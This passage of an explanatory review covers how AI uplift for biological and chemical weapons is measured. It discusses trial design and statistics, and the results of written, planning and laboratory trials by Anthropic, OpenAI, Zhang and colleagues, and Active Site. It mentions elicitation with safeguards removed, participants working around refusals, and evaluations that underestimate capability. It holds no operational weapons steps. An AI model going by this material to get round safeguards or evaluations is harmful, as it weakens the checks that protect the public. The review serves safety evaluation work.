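Vaccaro and colleagues prefer ratios, which hide the problem. The model doubles the score from 20 to 40 without the document and from 40 to 80 with it, so its uplift is 2 in both cases. But it adds 20 points in the first case and 40 in the second, and those points may decide whether a project succeeds. Suppose the project needs a score of 60. A person with only the document or only the model fails, while a person with both succeeds. Saying that the model is half responsible would wrongly suggest that half the danger remains without it.

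The table also leaves out the model's score without the person. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring it, because a person who seems to collaborate may only be passing on the model's answers. They divide the joint score by the person's score alone or the model's score alone, whichever is better. If the model scored 80 with the document and no person, the ratio would be 80 ÷ 80 = 1, and the person would have added nothing. If it scored 50, the ratio would be 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6, evidence that the two do better together.

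Researchers who study AI agents have a similar problem with *harnesses*, the programs that run a model and connect it to its tools. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes experiments that vary the model and the harness independently while keeping the tasks, tools and resource limits the same. Each harness has its own set of design choices, so the experiments compare complete pairs of model and harness.

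### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Calling a model not dangerous means claiming that no plausible user could succeed with it, even with all the documents and tools they could obtain. Failure without any documents is weak evidence for this claim, because the next user may supply some. Evaluators who want to rule out danger should therefore provide ample information and tools and turn off the model's safeguards. If the model still fails, they don't need to decide how much of a success to attribute to the model rather than to the help it received.

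The strength of a failure as evidence that a model lacks a capability depends on how differently capable and incapable models would do on the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the arithmetic for safety tests in general, and it applies here too. Suppose that on a generous test a capable model succeeds 90% of the time and an incapable one 10%. An incapable model is then nine times as likely to fail, so one failure divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. On a closed-book test where the success rates are 20% and 10%, one failure lowers those odds by only about 11%.

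An evaluator can also give the model too much information. If the prompt contains the full solution and models succeed 90% of the time whether or not they are capable, the result doesn't help tell them apart. A good test supplies what a real user might have but still leaves work that an incapable model would get wrong.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts in which no harmful output appears. This result cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about fourteen, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only about a quarter. Running many more prompts would help, but it often takes less effort to give the model information that makes success likely if it has the capability at all.

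Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that even a generous test can't prove that a capability is absent. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one type of flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. They add that a model may pick up a missing skill from text in its prompt. For misuse, though, they think evaluators need to worry only about capabilities that people can bring out. Evaluators need to be better at this than attackers, and can gain an advantage by, for example, fine-tuning the model or using a version without safety training. They lose most of this advantage if the weights become public.

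*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and adding a margin of safety, because tests can underestimate a model. It is hard to know how large that margin should be. For GPT-4 Turbo's result on that benchmark, the margin would have had to cover a twentyfold increase.

Outside reviewers can at least look for signs of a weak test. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't crossed one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological risk, but the reviewers suspect that poor elicitation may have affected one of the automated tests.

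To show that a model adds danger, evaluators need a comparison in which only the model differs. In the example of the document and the model, a study comparing people who had neither with people who had both would find a gain of 60 points, and a careless reader would credit all of it to the model. The gain from the model would be 40 points if both groups had the document and 20 if neither did. Evaluators can give participants generous information in such a study as long as both groups receive it.

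A high score alone doesn't establish added danger, because a model can be as good as an expert teacher and still add little to what people could learn without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on a model that passed the threshold for expert-level instruction in every domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but the evaluation detected no scientific uplift in the chemical domain.

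A study can fail to detect uplift that exists, particularly if the study is small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing*, in which researchers decide in advance how large a gain would matter and call the model safe only if the data rule out a gain of that size. Suppose a gain of 15 points would matter, and a trial finds a gain of 5 points, plus or minus 15. The result isn't statistically significant, but the true gain could be as high as 20 points, so the trial hasn't shown that the model is safe. If the margin of error were 8 points, the highest plausible gain would be 13, and the researchers could rule out a gain of 15.

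## How much a person gains on written and computer tasks

The most direct way to measure uplift is an *uplift trial*, in which researchers give comparable people the same task and let only some of them use a model. Anthropic has run several because a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice. Anthropic compares the model with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative. These trials are expensive and still rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covers.

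### From recruitment to scoring

Researchers first decide whose gain they want to measure. Novices matter because there are so many of them, and experts matter because they start closer to being able to cause harm. Researchers also have to screen participants, since the tasks can teach them something dangerous. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and it kept the study small partly to limit how many people learned the material. The students it recruited were more educated and experienced than it had expected, so their results are a poor guide to ordinary undergraduates.

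The next step is to decide who gets the model. Randomly assigning people to work with or without the model makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Alternatively, each person can do some tasks with the model and others without it. This removes most of the effect of differences in ability between people, so the trial needs fewer of them. But someone who learns a technique from the model can use it later on tasks without the model, which makes the gain look smaller than it is.

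Both groups normally have internet access, and one group also gets the model. If researchers remove the model's safeguards, they measure what it could contribute to someone who had already bypassed them. If they leave the safeguards on, the result also reflects any time and help users lose to refusals.

Keeping the control group from using models has become difficult now that search engines have them built in. OpenAI threatened participants with disqualification, had a proctor watch the experts' screens, and confiscated the experts' phones. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of a model on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. Cheating in the control group makes the measured gain smaller than the true one. If the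 true gain is 20 points and a quarter of the control group secretly gets the same help, the trial will show a gain of only 15.

Some tasks have fixed answers. Experts grade the rest against a rubric, ideally without knowing who had the model. OpenAI's graders worked this way, and its rubric gave no credit for a step if the participant had missed an earlier step it depended on. Graders may still be able to tell the groups apart, because text written with a model looks different. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. OpenAI also notes that people using the internet don't always write down every detail they find, while a model produces long, detailed text by default, so a rubric that rewards completeness may partly reward verbosity.

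Finally, researchers can express the gain in points, as a plain ratio, or as an *odds ratio*. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it.

| Accuracy without and with the model (invented) | Gain in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 15 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 50% and 80% | 30 | 1.6 | 4 |

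A plain ratio of scores has a ceiling that depends on the control group. If controls score 50%, a perfect score is only twice as high. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but readers easily mistake it for the plain ratio, which is always smaller when the model helps.

### The 2024 trials

The first trials found little gain. Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, compared teams with and without language models in 2024 and concluded that the models did not yet increase people's access to information about biological attacks. OpenAI then tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although according to a footnote, a test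 of total accuracy alone would have been significant. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one and spent time trying to get around its refusals, so the experts' larger gain doesn't show that expertise helps people use a model. Neither version could browse the web. Later trials, with stronger models and different tasks, found much larger gains.

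### Eight benchmarks and 57 novices

Zhang and colleagues published the broadest of these trials in February 2026. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and long-form tasks. Each person in this second group typically did one task, in a randomly assigned condition.

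The eight benchmarks included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), World Class Bio and Humanity's Last Exam, all described in earlier sections. Two more multiple-answer tests covered human pathogens and molecular biology. LAB-Bench tests practical research skills such as reading figures and finding errors in protocols. The other two were ABC-Bench, a set of coding tasks, and Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for most of the written questions to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology. Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes and could stop if they had made no real progress since the previous entry.

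People in the model condition could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. This setup is closer to real use than a trial of a single model, since a user can ask one model to check another.

Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for controls. That is a gain of about 12 points, or roughly three and a half times the control accuracy. They were 4.16 times as accurate according to the paper's summary, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If controls score 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracies of about 12% to 27% with a model, so the gain is clear but its size is uncertain.

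The average also covers very different results.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human pathogens test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The VCT has the largest ratio in the table, but the coding task has by far the largest gain in points. On another coding task, neither group scored anything. This isn't evidence that models don't help with such work, because a small improvement wouldn't show up in the scores on a task that everyone fails.

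Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the VCT, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the pathogens test. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Extra time alone can't explain the novices' success, since the controls had just as long and their scores barely improved as they worked. But more time could have helped the experts, who know what to look for. The comparison shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore an expert who has less time on these questions, which is a weaker claim than saying the novice has reached expert level.

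A few participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted online in full, a problem that also affects search agents. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept LAB-Bench, where few questions were easy to find, and asked participants not to look at the answers. Leaks like these can lower the measured uplift, because the model has less to add when controls find the answers, or inflate it if only the participants with models find them.

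People in both groups were overconfident. When participants with models said they were completely sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for controls. An unnoticed mistake can set back a long project more than being stuck.

### When both groups have the key paper

Access to models didn't help on Long-Form Virology, a six-part exercise. Participants in both groups first had up to two hours to study the published paper that describes the method behind the task. Those without models averaged 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

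Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper caused this, because the task then required reading rather than searching the scientific literature. A model could help a novice find the paper as well as understand and apply it, but a trial that supplies the paper can measure only the help with understanding and applying it.

The models' own runs give this explanation some support. When tested alone, with web access but without the paper, the models consistently found and cited the right literature. So the researchers had given the control group something a model could have supplied.

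Other explanations are possible. Only about 15 people did the task. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points around the average, the margin of error on the difference between two groups this small is also about 20 points, so a true gain of 15 points would be consistent with the result. Some participants may also have asked a model about things that the paper explained better. Controls did better on three of the six parts and people with models did better on only one, which fits that explanation but could also be luck.

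To separate these explanations, researchers would need a trial with four groups, such as this invented one.

| | Internet only | Internet and model | Gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the paper** | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **With the paper** | 55 | 55 | 0 |

Here the model adds 25 points to the score of a novice starting from nothing, but does not improve the score of a student whose supervisor has supplied a reading list. A study that reports only the bottom row could lead a developer to release a model that greatly helps the people in the top row.

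The top row can also be the wrong choice. If the controls in a trial lack a document that anyone seriously attempting the task would already have, the measured gain includes the model's help in finding it. Researchers therefore need to decide before the trial what their imagined user already has.

Comparing people with models on this task is harder still. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero, which lowered the models' average. The instructions for human participants also accidentally left out a requirement that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in one part. Zhang and colleagues therefore marked people on the other seven criteria and models on all ten. The omission affected both groups of people equally, so it shouldn't bias the uplift.

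### Novices who score below the model they use

The best model working alone usually beat novices who had models to help them, scoring 49.2% to their 25.3% on the molecular biology test and 60.5% to their 42.2% on LAB-Bench. Part of the gap comes from picking the best model after seeing the results, since participants didn't know in advance which model would do best. On the pathogens test, the models' average score was 41.1%, almost identical to the novices' 41.3%.

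Participants also had trouble judging the models' answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who knows little biology may check a correct answer and reject it. If a model is right 49% of the time, and a user replaces a random half of its answers with guesses that are right 5% of the time, the user will score 27%, close to what the novices achieved on the molecular biology test. In the trial, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

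A developer who tested only the model would therefore have overestimated what these novices could do with it, by a factor of about two on the molecular biology test. The novices' scores could rise quickly, though, which testing them alone would not have shown. Copying a model's answer requires no knowledge of biology, and people may learn to do it simply because models become more reliable. For questions like these, the model's score alone is a reasonable estimate of what its users could soon reach. It is a worse estimate for a real project, where users have to formulate the questions themselves.

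Testing the model alone can also give too low a figure. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models work well together on less structured questions. But the trial used only 18 questions from the exam, and 27.8% is five out of 18, so the lead may amount to a single question. The participants could also search the web, while the models seem to have answered from a single prompt without search. Some of the difference may therefore come from retrieved information, including leaked answers, rather than teamwork.

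### Anthropic's trials

In the trial Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Controls had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Gain in points | Ratio |
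|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 17 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 38 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high, so an uplift of 5 times was impossible. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, 0.8 was also impossible, because it would have required a score of 105%. A developer that sets such thresholds before it knows the control group's score can easily choose ones that no model could reach.

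In practice, Anthropic judged the result against the 2.8 mark. Opus 4 scored below it, but too close for Anthropic to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the controls' true average had been 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of about 2.9. Even with the gain, the plans fell well short of working, because every participant made critical mistakes.

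In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. The participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
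|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group using Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic had set its threshold for notable capability at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

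A rough calculation shows how much ratio and absolute uplift can differ on a task like this. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 4.3 failures per protocol would mean about a 0.7% chance of a protocol with none, and an average of 6.6 would mean about a 0.03% chance. Success would be about 27 times as likely with the newer model, but still very unlikely. Under the same assumptions, a group that just reached Anthropic's mark would write a flawless protocol about 15% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these percentages are only an illustration.

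The table also shows the limits of comparing trials. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less useful for this task, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other groups had three. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be chance. As in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the model did about as well alone as with people, even though these people were trained biologists.

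Anthropic ran a second trial of the same model, with ten biologists each using it to plan a catastrophic scenario. There was no control group. Instead, expert graders judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and whether the plan could work. They rated none as both heavily assisted by the model and likely to succeed. Graders can judge whether a plan is good but have to guess what the biologist would have written without the model, so this design is better for judging whether people with the model can succeed than for measuring what the model adds.

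### How the weaknesses affect the results

Small groups mainly cause trials to miss real gains. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points, researchers need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. Anthropic's groups have been far smaller. In a June 2026 trial on chemical weapons, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations. As OpenAI points out, standard statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm.

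The lack of blinding probably has the opposite effect, making the gain look larger. A chatbot has no equivalent of a placebo, so participants know which group they are in, and controls who feel disadvantaged may give up sooner. Giving them an older model would partly hide the difference, but it would also change the baseline.

Refusals lower the measured gain when the safeguards are on. About 10% of the student conversations in OpenAI's 2024 study included a refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure comes from automatic labelling of what people wrote about their work, so it includes anyone who had trouble and didn't mention it. The labelling also looks unreliable on refusals, because it marked 22% of control participants as having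 met one from a model, although they weren't allowed to use models. The large gains on most tasks are better evidence that the safeguards left plenty of help available.

Trials also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the data collection by Zhang and colleagues, and only 11% of participants used it. By the time the paper appeared, developers had released several stronger models. On the VCT, GPT-6.2 Astra alone now scores more than twice what the novices scored with the models of 2025. No single conversion factor would let researchers rerun only the tests of models alone and scale up the old human results, because novices with models scored about half as much as the best model on molecular biology and more than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam. An old trial that found a large gain still gives a rough lower limit, provided that newer models are no less helpful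 to people, but an old trial that found no gain is poor evidence about current models.

The last weakness is that participants may be bad at using the model. Anthropic's recent exercises address this by pairing biologists with experts in using language models. In June 2026, six such pairs had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

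That time saving is an estimate, since no pair worked without the model. The result for specialists also weakened when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs. This time the two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than the three generalist pairs, but the graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' work from generalists'. In its wider testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In the rice exercise, for example, the specialists noticed that the model had left out a trade-off between several resistance genes.

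## From information to laboratory work

The trials described so far ended with a written answer, a plan or a computer program. Someone trying to cause harm with biology would also have to do laboratory work, and many researchers doubt that a model can teach a beginner to do it.

### The case for a skill barrier

The doubt rests on tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a biosafety officer describes acquiring it gradually over nearly three decades. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, describes three kinds. *Weak* tacit knowledge is judgment that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, such as a steady hand. *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know part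 of the work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* makes the best-known argument that a lack of such knowledge limits weapons-making. She studied past state and terrorist programmes and found that they rarely achieved what their backers expected, however much they spent. She considers the lack of specialised knowledge the greatest barrier, ahead of money and materials, because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the same limit applies to AI, because people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, while a model trained on the whole internet has learned only from written descriptions of them. If this is right, even a model with all the relevant information would be of little help to a novice.

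Revill and Jefferson take a middle position and argue that information technology has partly eroded the barrier. A video, for instance, can show a technique that a paper only names. A model can also answer questions about one person's failed attempt, which turns some weak tacit knowledge into explicit advice. Brent and McKelvey (*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, 2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their evidence consists of examples, not a trial of people in a laboratory.

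Jia and colleagues object to treating all tacit knowledge as one barrier. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, citing the 7,500 students, some still at school, who compete each year in iGEM, an engineering biology contest. But most of those students presumably have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone could do alone.

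### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers ran the test at Active Site, a research nonprofit, in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the study's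 devices and network for the internet-only group, and four people reported using them occasionally.

Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The researchers told them what to produce but not how. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

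The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which together simulate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials. Four people with models completed all three tasks, compared with five in the control group. The table gives the success rates reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the ratios that Hong and colleagues calculated.

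| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
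| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and people with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in that task was larger, 80% versus 62.5%, and significant. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

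The clearest gain was in growing cells, which is surprising because the work depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Even so, more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Assembling DNA involves more planning on a computer, but the group with models did slightly worse at it. If models could easily supply information but not skill, one would expect the opposite pattern.

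The group with models also got further on tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

### What the interval does and doesn't rule out

Comparing four successes with five can't show much. If the true success rate without models is 6.6%, the interval for the core tasks allows the rate with models to be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

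Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That means there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in this range, if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The probability that models help at all came out at about 86%. (Active Site's summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which is for the core tasks only.)

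If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% would complete it with a model, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%. That range includes a small harm, no effect and more than a doubling of the success rate. It makes a fivefold gain very unlikely, although Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about that size on one set of written virology questions.

The result surprised the subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who had tried to predict it. They had expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This trial is good evidence that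 the models of mid-2025 didn't give novices a fivefold uplift. It can't establish whether they doubled a novice's chances, which might also matter.

Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of participants to succeed without models and 40% with them. Far fewer did, so the researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Requiring all three core tasks adds to the problem because the chances of completing each one multiply. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks has a 12.5% chance of completing all three. Raising each chance to 60% brings that to 21.6%, so a modest gain on each task can produce a large gain overall. But a model's bad advice on one task can cancel much of its benefit on the others.

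### The Los Alamos pilot

The results of a smaller trial agree with the step-by-step results but add little certainty. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model. They had three days to get harmless laboratory bacteria to make a protein from a piece of DNA that the researchers supplied, and anyone who failed could try once more.

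| Outcome | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every step at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed every step within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The groups' final results differ by one person. If each of the ten people had a 50% chance of success with or without the model, the group with the model would still do better about 38% of the time. It would lead by two or more people, as it did at the first attempt, about 17% of the time.

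The staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This was sensible in a pilot because it let people attempt more of the steps, but it means neither group's score measures what a novice could do alone. The help may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, since more people in the control group failed at the first attempt.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think observation is more useful than significance tests in studies like this. While preparing the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text-based o1 seemed to solve that problem, but some users said its long answers slowed them down. They also suggest choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a model can't help much with a task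 most people can already do. The larger trial shows the risk of choosing tasks that are too hard.

### Why the models didn't help more

People disagree about what the main result of the larger trial means. Some took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse by novices. Two findings support this interpretation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work being done. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using models also came to think them less helpful, while people without them became surer that a model would have helped.

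The transcripts suggest another explanation, that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at the part of the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer, which was choosing the right pieces from a list and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so the hands-on work seemed to be the obstacle.

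But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 33 people had used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those had also used a method that could work. Of these 29 people, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

These figures give a rough estimate of the benefit of better advice. Of the 60 people, 48% had a workable plan and 41% of those succeeded, for an overall success rate of 20%. If a model had given all 60 a workable plan, and those who lacked one had been as good at the bench as those who already had one, the overall rate would have been 41%. That is probably too optimistic, because people who plan well may also be more careful in the lab. Even at 41%, most people with a workable plan would have failed, so hands-on skill did matter.

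Newer models should do better on the planning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly written prompts much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift. More uplift seems likely for the DNA task, but there is less reason to expect it for skills people learn by watching.

The participants may also have used the models badly. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that the trial measured the models' ability combined with people's skill in using them. For instance, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use of models and success at growing cells. This is weak evidence either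 way, because the estimate was so uncertain that heavier use could have more than doubled the odds of success or somewhat reduced them. The amount of use also doesn't show whether people asked good questions.

All these explanations could be partly true, and there were also too few successes to detect moderate gains easily. The trial is fairly good evidence that access to mid-2025 models didn't make novices several times better at this work. It is poor evidence that a lack of skill will keep holding them back, because in the one task where researchers have traced the failures closely, many of the failures began with a wrong plan.

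A new trial could test this, but none of similar size seems to have appeared since February 2026. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the written benchmark LAB-Bench, and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes about two trials a year, each covering several models, with cheaper tests in between. If a later trial found a problem, a company could then tighten the model's safeguards, unless it had already published the model's weights.

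### People who already have some training

Critics of the trial argue that it studied the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree already knows how to handle equipment, asks better questions and can spot bad advice, so a model may only need to fill a few gaps. On this view, trained people will benefit first, and a developer who waits for novices to succeed will recognise the risk too late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring disciplines, and that how much users gain may depend on what they already know.

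The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. Its example is a reason to worry about trained people, but its biological attacks failed, so training alone wasn't enough.

There are also far more novices than experts. In a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs, if one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, the expected number would be about 300 in the general population and 0.2 among the PhDs. The two groups would pose equal risk only if each person with a PhD were 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The ratio could be that high if a novice's chance is close to zero, but it would fall quickly if models raised that chance. Developers therefore have reason to measure how much models help both groups.

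No published laboratory trial seems to have done this with experienced participants. Anthropic's trials with trained biologists tested only written work. The closest evidence is a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The report covers ordinary research, where people choose when to use AI, so it can't show what a model would add to a particular task.

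One obstacle is that experts differ so much from each other. Critics have proposed comparing each expert's performance on two different tasks of similar difficulty, one done with a model and one without. Half would start with the model and half without it, so that practice didn't favour either condition.

Suppose a recent graduate needs 40 hours for such a task, a veteran needs 10, and a model saves each of them a quarter of the time. If a trial by chance gave the model only to the graduate, it would compare the graduate's 30 hours with the veteran's 10, and the model would seem to triple the time needed. Comparing each person's time without and with the model shows the saving of a quarter, from 40 hours to 30 for the graduate and from 10 to 7.5 for the veteran. Ordinary random assignment would also work with enough people, but recruiting a hundred experts for weeks of laboratory work is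 hard.

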